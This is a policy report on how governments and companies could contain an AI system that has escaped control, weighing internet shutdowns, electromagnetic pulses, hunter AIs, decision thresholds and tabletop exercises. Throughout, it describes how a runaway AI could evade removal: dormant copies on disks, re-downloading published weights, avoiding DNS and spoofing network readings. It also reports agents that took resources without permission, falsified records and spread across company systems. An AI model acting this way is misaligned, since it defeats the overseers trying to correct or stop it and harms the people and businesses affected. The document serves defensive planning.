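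Other differences favour the defenders. Conficker was well under a megabyte and ran unnoticed on neglected office and home computers. The larger Qwen model's files are more than 100,000 times as large. The owner of an expensive AI server has a financial reason to notice that somebody else is using it, and cloud companies bill their customers for usage. An AI system that depends on such servers would probably never reach millions of machines. A version that worked on TV boxes would be more like Conficker, because hardly anyone checks what their TV box is doing or installs security updates on it.

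### Dormant copies

A copy of the system is harder to find when it is not running. It then uses no chips and sends no traffic, so it leaves none of the traces that Air and colleagues list. It may be on a backup disk that nobody has connected for months.

Missed copies make it risky to end a containment measure. Suppose a government cuts a region's networks for a week, and responders remove 1,000 running copies but miss one stored on a disk. When the networks come back, somebody restores the disk as part of an ordinary recovery. If the copy starts while the same machines are still unrepaired and the passwords still work, it can spread as it did before, as Gruetzemacher warns.

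Responders can make this less likely by using the week to repair the weakness that the system exploited, cancel its accounts, replace stolen passwords and set their monitoring software to detect the copies. The surviving copy would then be less able to spread and easier to find when it restarted. Responders could also reconnect a few networks at a time, so that an outbreak in one did not immediately reach the rest. None of this neutralises the system, but it could push the copying rate below the removal rate, in which case the copies would eventually die out.

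How hard a system is to shut down depends largely on why control was lost. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental loss of control, such as several automated systems reacting to each other in an escalating spiral, from adversarial loss of control, in which a system works against the people trying to stop it. In an accidental case, responders may only need to disable the links between the systems, since none has hidden a copy of itself. An adversarial system might expect containment and store copies in advance.

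Responders would also have to decide when to stop looking. If a search finds nothing for a month, the copies could all be gone, or some could be dormant. Each day of containment would cost money and perhaps lead to deaths, so the people in charge would be under pressure to conclude that the copies are gone. They could test the search by planting harmless files and counting how many the searchers find. If the searchers miss one planted file in 20, they have probably missed real copies too.

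### Weights that anyone can download

If a runaway system used a model with published weights, deleting every copy the system made would not eliminate the model, because thousands of people would still have the same file for ordinary purposes. A search for the file would find mostly their copies, so finding it on a disk would be weak evidence that the machine was involved with the runaway system.

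The system may not need to carry the weights with it. Zhou and Freeman note that an AI worm could download them again from a public website. In a minority of Palisade's successful runs, the agent did this unprompted, downloading the model from Hugging Face instead of copying it from the first machine. A dormant copy could therefore be very small, consisting of some software, the system's instructions and perhaps its notes and passwords. Hugging Face could remove the file, which would slow down a system that relied on it, but people who had already downloaded it would still have their copies.

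Responders can still eliminate a particular runaway agent by removing its software, instructions and accounts. The published model alone has no goals until somebody sets it to work. But responders cannot stop another person from building a similar agent with the same model and, as UK AISI explains, developers cannot correct a weakness in published weights once other people are hosting them.

Barnett and colleagues list one technical idea that would help: designing models to run only on specified hardware. A stolen or published copy would then be difficult to use elsewhere. They rated the technology's readiness as low in July 2025, and it would not restrict models that people have already downloaded.

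## Internet shutdown, electromagnetic pulse and AI used against AI

If copies of a runaway system are running in many countries and nobody has a complete list of them, responders could try to disable something every copy needs, or release software that attacks copies wherever it finds them. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three such measures for RAND: shutting down the internet worldwide, damaging electronics with an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space, and using other AI programs to fight the rogue one. People often suggest these measures, which Vermeer called "wild options" in Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), without asking whether they would work or whether they would do as much harm as they prevented.

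### The emergency Vermeer assumes

In Vermeer's scenario, a rogue AI has spread around the world or is about to, and the authorities have established that it is an imminent and catastrophic threat to people's well-being and the continuity of the US government. The AI may control physical equipment and keep running without human maintenance. This scenario goes far beyond the OpenAI incident of July 2026.

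Vermeer also limited the analysis to measures that could reach the whole world and that the United States could carry out alone and at short notice. Microwave weapons and air strikes on power stations did not qualify because they would be hard to use on a global scale. Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, although they would probably be an important part of any wider strategy. The analysis also excluded plans that several governments had agreed on and rehearsed beforehand, which limits what its results can show.

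### How networks find each other

The internet consists of many thousands of networks run separately by internet providers, companies, universities and governments. Each has its own blocks of numerical addresses. Its routers (the machines that forward traffic) announce these blocks to neighbouring networks, which add themselves to the path and pass the announcement on. From these announcements, each network builds a table of routes to the others. This system is called the Border Gateway Protocol, or BGP. If a network withdraws its announcements, other networks lose their routes to it and cannot send it traffic.

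A few very large companies, called Tier 1 networks, form the internet's backbone. Vermeer estimates that if all of them withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of them are probably based outside the United States, and there is no official list. Other networks would detect a failure on this scale immediately, and their automatic systems might start to reverse it. A capable AI that controlled some routers could also set up its own routes through smaller networks.

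The other possible target is the domain name system, which turns a name such as example.org into a numerical address. A user's computer normally sends the name to a server called a resolver. If the resolver doesn't know the answer, it asks one of the root servers at the top of the system, which refers it to the servers for ".org". Those refer it to the server for example.org.

The domain name system has 13 named root servers, but their 12 operators run nearly 2,000 copies of them around the world. Nine of the operators have their headquarters in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer therefore considers the domain name system an easier target than the internet's routes, at least for the US government.

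Disabling the DNS root would take effect slowly because resolvers store the answers they receive. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day. Recovery could be slow for the same reason. In *Internet Kill Switches Demystified*, Rothenberger, Asoni and colleagues (2017) found that resolvers could keep some of the root's security records for 24 to 48 hours, so a correction would take time to reach everyone.

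A more basic problem is that software can communicate without domain names. An agent could store the numerical addresses of its other copies in a file and contact them directly. Blocking domain names hampered Conficker because it needed them to get its instructions. If an AI had prepared for this, the main effect of disabling the domain name system would be to stop people from using websites and email.

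### Whether the operators would obey

Vermeer's plan for the name system assumes that the US government could take control of all 12 root operators. One of them, ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, refused a much smaller request in 2022. Four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's deputy prime minister had asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domains, including .ru, and to shut down the root servers in Russia.

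ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, replied that the organisation had no authority to impose sanctions and acted to keep politics out of the internet's workings, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off*. In *Reply to the Deputy Prime Minister, Minister of Digital Transformation of Ukraine* (2022), a message to its own community that accompanied the letter, ICANN wrote of the internet that "No one actor can control it or shut it down."

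The case is only a rough guide, because Ukraine had no legal power over ICANN, which is based in California, and was asking for action against one country in a war. A US court or president could put far more pressure on an American organisation, especially if everyone was in danger. But the refusal suggests that operators would want convincing evidence before they disabled the name system for the whole world, and Vermeer's scenario leaves little time to persuade them.

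Newer security standards could make a shutdown easier to order. They attach digital signatures to routes and domain names so that routers and resolvers can detect forgeries, but the signatures depend on a few central authorities. Rothenberger and colleagues regard this as a weakness, because whoever controls an authority could make a network or a whole country's domain names unreachable. Adoption has been slow, particularly for routes. In a 2022 survey cited by Vermeer, only 15% of participants in a routing-security programme had reviewed or tested an early version of the standard for signing routes.

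### Cutting the cables

Routers and name servers are software controls, and Vermeer thinks a rogue AI might keep using the underlying cables without them. Physical disconnection would be more reliable but much more work. Networks connect at more than 1,000 exchange points, and companies had laid or planned more than 600 undersea cables by early 2025. Satellites and many private links between companies also carry traffic. Vermeer concludes that nobody could disconnect all of this quickly enough to matter.

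Internet traffic is much more concentrated than the equipment. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most of it. According to one 2016 estimate, 50% to 70% of all traffic passed through data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia.

A partial cut like this would delay copying much more than communication. The larger Qwen model that Palisade tested has weights of about 119 gigabytes. Transferring them would take about 16 minutes at one gigabit per second, or about 26 hours if congestion cut the speed to 1% of that. A 1,000-word message would still arrive in a fraction of a second, so copies in different countries could keep coordinating.

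Slowing the copying helps because responders have to remove copies faster than the system makes them. Gruetzemacher argues on similar grounds that a network shutdown doesn't have to be complete to be disruptive, although the system would probably keep spreading. Cutting long-distance cables would do little to stop copying within one city or data centre, or to stop a system whose weights were already on local machines, as they might be for a popular published model.

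### Iran's shutdowns in 2026

Iran disconnected its people from the global internet twice in 2026, during protests in January and again during the war that began on February 28. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) dates the second shutdown from March 1 to May 26, or 86 days. In the study's daily scans, the number of internet-connected machines in Iran that were visible from abroad fell from about 935,000 in early January to between 10,000 and 11,000 in late March, or roughly 1%. Cloudflare (2026), which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, saw traffic from Iran fall to well under 1% of its previous level.

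Iran could do this because a single state company runs the gateway that carries most of its international traffic. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) describes how traffic came to a near standstill in a little over two hours. The company left most of Iran's routes in place and discarded the traffic when it arrived. The network-monitoring company Kentik contrasts this with Egypt's shutdown in 2011, when the authorities withdrew the routes and made the country completely unreachable. Discarding traffic at the gateway lets a government keep approved users online.

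A determined government can therefore cut off about 90 million people and keep them cut off for almost three months. But the remaining 1% matters more when containing a runaway AI than when suppressing protests. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that many of the machines still visible belonged to mobile operators, hosting companies and the state's own network. Others had never been behind the gateway. Almost all traffic for ArvanCloud, a large Iranian cloud company, went through locations abroad. A video company had 5 of its 15 address blocks on a foreign delivery network, and the gateway could not have blocked those without affecting that network's other customers.

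An earlier shutdown was even less complete. Aceto and colleagues report that Iran reduced its international traffic by about 90% in June 2025, yet millions of people kept some access to the global internet. An AI trying to escape would have the same options, and it would need only one machine still connected.

Iran has also built a domestic network to keep government and other critical services working when the gateway is closed. This makes a long shutdown easier to endure, but copies of an AI inside the country could use the domestic network too.

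Responders might find it hard to tell whether a cut had worked. Between 80% and 88% of Iran's address blocks still appeared in the world's routing tables throughout the 2026 shutdowns, so anyone who checked only the tables would have missed the shutdowns. After each one ended, scans showed about 3.6 times as many machines as before. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka traced most of the increase to gateway equipment that was answering for roughly three million machines that did not exist. An AI that controlled network equipment might produce false readings like these on purpose.

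The economic cost is uncertain. The usual official figure is about $38 million a day. *Countering Misinformation* (2026), by ASL19, a group that works on internet freedom in Iran, traces this figure to a January statement by Iran's communications minister and notes that the details of the calculation are unclear. An official at Iran's Chamber of Commerce put direct losses at $30–40 million a day and indirect damage at $70–80 million, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. At $38 million a day, the 86-day shutdown would have cost about $3.3 billion.

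An economist told the German broadcaster DW that the disruption had affected around 70% of Iranian businesses. OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) describes young people who lost their online incomes and a woman in Tehran who for months could barely speak to her sons abroad.

A worldwide shutdown would probably cost far more per person than Iran's did, because Iran had years of practice, a domestic network to fall back on, and trading partners whose networks still worked. Gruetzemacher warns that even a few days without digital infrastructure could severely disrupt supply chains, which nobody has experienced on a national or global scale.

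### How an electromagnetic pulse damages electronics

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the atmosphere releases gamma rays, which knock electrons out of the air molecules below. The Earth's magnetic field bends the paths of these electrons, and their motion sends a very strong, very short pulse of radio energy towards the ground. The pulse creates a voltage in any piece of metal that can act as an antenna, including wires and the tracks on a circuit board.

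Engineers divide the pulse into three parts. E1 is fast and threatens electronics. E2 resembles lightning. E3 is slower and pushes current through long power lines, which can damage the grid.

At its strongest, E1 produces a field of about 50,000 volts per metre. A one-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts, which Vermeer says could permanently damage small components. Longer wires would pick up more. Above a certain size, a larger bomb makes little difference to the peak field.

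Buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field about tenfold, to 5,000 volts per metre, so the same antenna would pick up only 50 volts. Concrete and masonry also weaken it, but less. Many devices have some built-in protection against static electricity, and the damage to a device may also depend on whether it is switched on and which way its wires face. Vermeer considers the overall damage essentially unpredictable without setting off a weapon.

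The best-known test, Starfish Prime, took place on July 9, 1962, when the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. In Hawaii, roughly 1,450 kilometres away, it put out some 300 street lights, set off burglar alarms and damaged a telephone link, though most of Honolulu's lights stayed on. Radiation from the explosion also disabled several satellites over the following months.

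Starfish Prime showed that a nuclear explosion in space can damage equipment far away, but it is weak evidence of what would happen to a modern data centre. Hawaii was a long way from the point below the explosion, so it did not experience the strongest field. Today's chips are much more delicate than most electronics of 1962, but data centres have thick walls and surge protection. Nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon in space since that year, so there has been no such test on modern equipment.

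### How many explosions, and what would survive

An explosion at a higher altitude affects a larger area but produces a weaker field. Vermeer estimates that a single explosion could affect more than a million square kilometres, but that the field would exceed 75% of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions.

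For the world, Vermeer gives a deliberately simple example in which 10% of the land needs covering:

- Land to cover: 10% of 150 million km² = 15 million km²
- Bursts needed: 15 million km² ÷ 100,000 km² per burst = 150

Covering all the land would take ten times as many bursts. They would also have to be separated by a gap of unknown length, because each one ionises the air that the next one needs. A system that detected the first bursts might use the gap to protect itself.

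The computers that responders would most want to destroy with an electromagnetic pulse are also the most likely to survive it. A large data centre houses its computers in a solid building, and some operators have added shielding against such pulses. For this reason, *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, suggests that even this extreme measure might not be enough. Backups and unplugged spare machines might also survive. Electronics in ordinary homes would have less protection.

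The pulse would probably be more effective against the power grid. A grid failure could eventually stop data centres too, once their generators ran out of fuel. But it would also leave hospitals, water pumps and food warehouses without power, perhaps for months if the pulse had destroyed equipment that is slow to replace. Gruetzemacher expects that a widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure would affect billions of people through the loss of medical care, food and water. Grid operators could cut the same electricity with ordinary switches and turn it back on later. The only advantage of nuclear weapons is that the United States would not need the operators' cooperation.

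Other nuclear powers would be the most immediate danger. Russia or China would see American missiles launch and then lose much of its own infrastructure, which would look like the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer warns that even partner nations might respond in kind unless Washington had credibly explained its intentions beforehand.

An attack would also have to harm the AI more than it harmed people's ability to fight it. If copies of the AI survived in shielded buildings while people lost their computers, phones and electricity, those copies would face less opposition. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be a viable option and that authorities who know where the system is running would do better to cut the power there. The evidence supports the stronger conclusion that a pulse would make sense only against a system that was too widespread to locate, still relied on unprotected equipment,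 and threatened more deaths than the attack would cause. It is hard to think of a realistic case that meets all of these conditions.

### Programs that hunt and programs that crowd out

Vermeer's remaining proposal is to use software that spreads by itself, as the rogue AI does. A "hunter/killer" program would search computers for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. "Digital vermin", an idea from Vermeer's RAND colleague Edward Geist, would multiply on as many machines as possible and use up their computing resources on pointless work, leaving little for the rogue AI.

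Vermin would not need to recognise the rogue AI, which is useful when its copies look like ordinary software. They would work best by filling memory. A large model has to keep its weights in memory while it runs, so it might not be able to start if vermin had already filled that memory. Taking processor time would only slow it down. If vermin took nine-tenths of the processor time on the 15 TV boxes in Anthropic's experiment, the model on them would need about seven hours to write 1,000 tokens, instead of 43 minutes.

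The vermin would also disrupt every other program on an infected machine, including the software that hospitals and utilities use. They would leave the rogue AI's weights on the disk, so the AI could start again once somebody removed the vermin.

A hunter AI would do less collateral damage if it worked, but it would need to be more capable. It would have to identify the rogue AI, overcome its defences, and adapt to changes in its behaviour. If the rogue AI used published weights, the hunter would also have to distinguish rogue copies from the many legitimate ones.

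Both programs would have to break into computers, and Palisade's experiments showed that existing models can already do this when the defences are weak. But a rogue AI that has taken over a machine may fix the weakness it used, which would keep out other intruders. A hunter that reads files and messages might also find text that the rogue AI wrote to mislead it.

The hunter would have a considerable advantage in computing power, because a government could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have only the machines it had taken over. Vermeer thinks this could compensate for the restrictions people would place on the hunter, provided that more computing power makes it more capable in practice.

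### Keeping control of the defenders

Vermeer classes both programs as "tool AI", meaning narrow systems with little or no ability to act independently. The hunter doesn't fit that description well because, as Vermeer acknowledges, it may need the same independence as its opponent to compete with it, and this may be incompatible with human control. If people had to approve each deletion, the rogue AI could copy itself faster than they could respond. Letting the hunter act alone would mean releasing a second powerful system that breaks into computers and spreads by itself, and hoping it didn't turn against people.

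The vermin present a similar difficulty. Ideally they would have a built-in way to shut them all down afterwards, but the rogue AI might discover and use it. Vermeer treats this off switch as optional, because stopping the rogue AI could be more urgent than cleaning up later. Without one, people might have to remove two self-spreading programs, the rogue AI and the vermin.

A much simpler program, a worm called Welchia, has already caused trouble of this kind. Released in August 2003, it broke into Windows computers, removed another worm called Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's fix for the weakness that Blaster exploited. Its search for more computers generated so much traffic that it slowed or disrupted many of the networks it was meant to help. It was programmed to delete itself in 2004. A program that could change its own code and learn from its opponent, neither of which Welchia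 could do, would be considerably harder to predict.

Responders could avoid some of these problems by asking computer owners for permission. Most owners would presumably be glad to have a rogue AI removed, and they could install a hunter themselves and give it the access it needs. Its makers could then leave out the ability to break in or spread. But it would miss machines whose owners did nothing, as happened with Conficker.

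### Hunting after containment

Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, thinks hunters and vermin are better suited to cleaning up after the system has been contained, because people can cut off what the system depends on faster by disconnecting it. Vermeer suggests roughly the reverse order: AI tools first, then an internet shutdown to limit further spread, and an electromagnetic pulse only if everything else has failed.

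Gruetzemacher's order is more convincing for a system that is spreading quickly. A hunter that starts while the networks are open has to catch copies that can move to other machines and warn each other. Once responders have isolated a network, neither the copies inside it nor the hunter can leave, so if the hunter misbehaves, the damage is limited to that network. Staff would have to install the hunter separately in each network, which is slow but lets them see how it behaves in one before they use it in the next.

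Vermeer's order could still be right at an early stage, when there are only a few copies and an internet shutdown would be out of proportion. Gruetzemacher's own scale of responses is consistent with this, since it lists AI countermeasures among the mildest steps, alongside closer monitoring and isolating individual systems.

### Whether preparation would change the result

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, although AI tools look more promising than an internet shutdown or an electromagnetic pulse. Vermeer also concludes that planning and coordination before a crisis could make other responses available, and that preventing such a crisis is especially important because good remedies may not exist.

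The failure of measures that one country takes at short notice does not show that prepared, coordinated measures would also fail. Vermeer does not claim this, and the second conclusion suggests the opposite. Many of the obstacles come from the assumptions, but others would remain however well governments prepared.

| Obstacle | Could preparation help? |
|---|---|
| Most backbone networks are outside US control | Yes, if other governments agreed in advance to issue the same order |
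| Too many exchange points and cables to disconnect quickly | Partly, by installing equipment for rapid disconnection; satellites and private links would remain |
| An AI can communicate without the name system | No |
| Nuclear powers may mistake a pulse for an attack | Partly, through prior agreements that they might not trust in a crisis |
| Nobody knows how much damage a pulse would do | Very little, without a nuclear test in space |
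| A hunter may escape human control | Partly, by testing it on isolated networks |
| Dormant copies may survive | Very little |

Preparation helps most with network shutdowns, and there is some evidence of this from Iran. *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran*, from Georgia Tech's outage-monitoring project IODA, cites an assessment by another group, Project Ainita, that the January 2026 shutdown looked rushed. That shutdown cut off the domestic network and approved users' SIM cards, both of which had kept working during the 2025 shutdown. If the assessment is right, better preparation would have spared services that the authorities wanted to keep. However, they may have cut domestic communications deliberately to stop people from organising protests, in which case the comparison is only weak evidence about preparation.

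Cooperating governments could also try something easier than a global shutdown. Each could disconnect its own country temporarily, search for copies there, and reconnect only to countries that had finished searching. Suppose 1,000 copies are spread evenly over ten countries and responders have a 99.9% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding them all is still only 37%, as before, but each country has a 90% chance of clearing its own 100 copies. A copy that survived in one country could not immediately spread back to the other nine. Not every government would have to take part, since the participants could stay disconnected from those that refused.

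The plan depends on countries being able to disconnect themselves from the internet. Iran can do so because it has forced its international traffic through very few gateways, which is also how it censors the internet. The United States and most of Europe have many more connections, with many different owners. Vermeer thinks a reliable physical shutdown would require significant changes to the internet's infrastructure. Those changes would let every participating government cut off its own citizens, and some would probably do so long before any AI emergency.

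Other preparations carry less risk of abuse. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) recommends setting up dedicated teams and placing resources in advance in case an AI escapes human control. Gruetzemacher proposes strengthening supplies of food, medicine and power so that people could get through a shutdown. Officials might then be more willing to order one early, and the same supplies would help in a war or a natural disaster.

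Vermeer's case for prevention is strong for the emergency the paper assumes, but an earlier response might still work. Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to shut down systems that are still confined to data centres. Even the best preparations would have to take effect before the system had spread much further, because no agreement between governments would enable them to find a copy on a disconnected disk.

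## Deciding when to act

Responders have the best chance of stopping a runaway system while it has few copies, but that is also when they know least about it. Switching off a machine may take a minute, but first somebody has to recognise that something is wrong, find the cause, and accept the damage that the response will do. Even an effective measure will come too late if any of these steps takes too long.

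### When a stop is worth its cost

A simple rule is to act when the probability that the emergency is real, multiplied by the harm that acting would avert, exceeds the cost of acting. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm about a model that many businesses use. In this invented example, stopping the model for a day would cost $200 million and, if the alarm is true, avert $10 billion in damage. Dividing the cost by the harm averted gives the lowest probability at which stopping is worthwhile, here 2%. An official who thought the alarm had a 5% chance of being true should stop the model, even though the alarm is probably false.

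This threshold rises with delay because stopping the system later prevents less harm. The table assumes that the preventable harm halves every six hours.

| Time of the stop | Harm averted if the alarm is true | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | $10 billion | 2% |
| After 12 hours | $2.5 billion | 8% |
| After 24 hours | $625 million | 32% |
| After 36 hours | $156 million | Not worthwhile even if certain |

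After 36 hours the off switch still works, but using it costs more than it saves.

Waiting also has a benefit, since investigators may find out whether the alarm is true. Suppose they would know for certain after 12 hours, and the official initially thinks there is a 5% chance that it is true.

- Stop now: 5% × $10 billion − $200 million = an expected gain of $300 million
- Wait, and stop only if the alarm is true: 5% × ($2.5 billion − $200 million) = $115 million

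Stopping now is better because the danger is growing. If it were not, a stop after 12 hours would still avert the full $10 billion. Waiting would be worth $490 million, and the official should investigate first. The decision depends heavily on how fast the system is spreading, which officials may not know.

If the stop has only a 50% chance of working, the threshold doubles to 4%. Disagreement among advisers is a weaker reason to hold back. If half of them put the probability at 1% and half at 9%, and the official trusts both groups equally, the official's estimate is still 5%.

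Whoever decides may also bear only part of the harm. A company that would lose all of the $200 million by stopping, but would suffer only a tenth of the damage from a real emergency, would want to be at least 20% sure before it acted.

### Recognising the event

An alarm is of little use if people misread it. At a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, staff blamed high-pressure alarms on a familiar problem with water in the pipes. The real cause was a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people halt dangerous systems, also cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3% of the unstable landing approaches that the rules require them to abandon.

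Practice may help. In February 2026, a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston for more than 20 minutes while riders passed without pressing the stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

An AI agent can also drift into harm through small steps, none of them alarming. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor caught about 95% of violations, on average nearly four steps in advance. If an agent takes a step every few seconds, people would have almost no time to act on that warning, but software could respond in time.

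Governments may learn of an incident much later than the developer. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the reporting deadlines. The European Union's code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. New York allows 72 hours. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in less than 24 hours.

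Even informed officials may not agree that they are in a crisis. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a government-backed model for cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed thresholds for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they faced instead of responding. They also had a reason to hesitate, because acting against the developer meant admitting that their own government had backed a dangerous product. Loss of control would probably be harder to recognise than these attacks, since criminals using a known model are a familiar kind of opponent.

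### Warning levels

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran two exercises involving a possible loss of control. In one, on April 8, 2025, players represented US agencies and foreign governments, including China's. They received ambiguous intelligence about an incident at a leading AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese breakthrough. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes a participant, Peter Huang, who said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it. Huang also doubted that anyone could write a plan to cover every scenario.

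IST has since proposed a warning scale modelled on systems such as Britain's terrorism threat levels. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) bases the scale on seven signs, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources.

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No signs in research, testing or ordinary use |
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
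| 2, medium | Several studies find the same sign, or isolated incidents occur in ordinary use |
| 3, high | Incidents show a consistent pattern, or two or more signs occur together |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, deliberate concealment, measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Controls and corrective measures fail, with large-scale harm |

The scale would give officials a common vocabulary, which the European players lacked. It is less suited to deciding what to do during a particular incident. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by level 4 the systems may already be in wide use, and that the time between detection and intervention may be too short to contain them.

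The July incident is also hard to classify. It began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but the agents acquired resources without permission, falsified records and harmed another company, which suggests level 4. An official who judged the incident by where it began would have treated it as routine.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Officials who recognise an attack may still not know who or what is behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on Robot Insurgency, a two-hour exercise that RAND designed for groups of ten to 16 and ran four times over two months from spring 2025. Of the 50 players across the four groups, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts. They played the president's senior national security advisers in a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future.

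In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power control systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, a week later in the game, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories. Their motives were unknown, and they did not communicate.

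The players' preferred response in the first turn depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | Relations with China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Confrontation |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | China joins the coalition |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Rapid, close cooperation |

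The players could not pursue all of these at once. The United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking China to help close down networks. A wrong guess would waste a week and could also alienate a government whose help the United States would need.

Players looked for "no-regret" measures, which they would take no matter who was responsible. They chose to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Wrongly isolating a data centre harms its customers, but a mistaken war would do far more harm. Uncertainty about further attacks made players more willing to take aggressive and disruptive action.

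In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the rogue agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted international cooperation, including with China. The two groups that discussed the public's role could not agree on whether to encourage civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous, because people might destroy equipment that responders needed.

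Players found that they lacked:

- a way to shut down selected robots, vehicles and control systems, working with the companies that make and run them
- experts and tools to analyse an AI system quickly, trace its origin, and tell an accident from a deliberate attack
- an effective means of counterattacking a rogue AI
- ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis
- backup systems for finance, food, health care and other essential services
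- a private channel to China for discussing a rogue AI
- communications they could trust

The players also wanted written plans for shutdowns, diplomacy, public messages and developing AI defences, as well as rules for fighting a rogue AI. They asked what their emergency measures would do to the economy and society, and nobody could tell them. To apply the simple rule, they needed good estimates of the harm acting would cause and of the probability that a rogue AI was responsible, and they had neither.

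The players in the game learned who the attacker was after a week. If the number of copies doubled daily, one copy would have become 128 by then. Identifying a real attacker might take longer, as it did after the break-in at Hugging Face, although the company could remove the agents without knowing whose they were. Knowing who is responsible matters most for diplomatic and military responses, and much less for cutting off a machine that is plainly causing harm.

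The exercise is better evidence of how officials would disagree than of which capabilities would solve the problem. Players named capabilities they wished they had, and Smith and colleagues suggest giving some of these to future groups to see whether they help.

### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher proposes settling part of the decision in advance by planning different responses to accidents and adversaries. Automatic circuit breakers would respond to an accidental loss of control, and people could reset them after separating the systems that were reacting to each other. Against an adversary, people would authorise each step of an escalation, with more severe measures requiring approval from a higher level of government. Each measure would stay in place until people had verified that the threat was gone.

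Both kinds of response have three classes of severity.

| Class | Effect on critical infrastructure | Circuit breakers for accidents | Escalation against an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or none beyond a single facility | Automatic kill switches, closed test environments, points where a person must approve an action | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, AI countermeasures |
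| 1 | Significant restrictions | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing up national networks | Shutting down networks or denying computing power, with international coordination |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns across several countries, cutting links between their infrastructure | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic damage |

Circuit breakers need little political support because markets, power grids and nuclear plants already have them, whereas severe escalation needs approval at the level of national security. Some of the larger "circuit breakers" still depend on human judgment, because a regulator who orders an emergency shutdown must first recognise the event and decide to act, just as an official facing an adversary must.

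Gruetzemacher also proposes a damage threshold for each class, under which a measure is justified only by harm of roughly the same order as the harm it would do. This stops officials from cutting a country's power over a minor incident. But if they count only damage already done, they will act too late against anything that grows quickly. Suppose an incident has caused $1 million in damage, the total doubles daily, and a network shutdown would cost $10 billion. The damage would take 14 days to reach the threshold, and by then it would have grown more than 16,000-fold. Officials should instead compare the harm a measure would do with the harm they expect it to prevent.

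### When nobody can tell an accident from an adversary

Suppose that one night, software agents that buy computing power for hundreds of companies start opening new cloud accounts and bidding up prices. When one cloud company suspends some of the agents, the rest buy more elsewhere. Each agent may be reacting to a shortage the others created, or a single system may be collecting resources under many names.

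Gruetzemacher acknowledges that complex AI systems can behave in ways that look adversarial without any strategic intent, and that the framework does not explain how responders would tell whether such intent is present.

In this case, the cloud companies may not need to know at first whether they face an accident or an adversary. They should suspend the accounts either way, and the answer matters only when they consider restoring them. If they mistake an adversary for an accident, they will restore the accounts within hours, and the system will resume with a better idea of what triggers a suspension. The opposite mistake will keep hundreds of legitimate businesses offline while investigators search for an adversary that does not exist. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a method from safety engineering to AI, counts keeping a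 control action in place for the wrong length of time as one of four kinds of failure, along with not acting when necessary, acting needlessly and acting too late.

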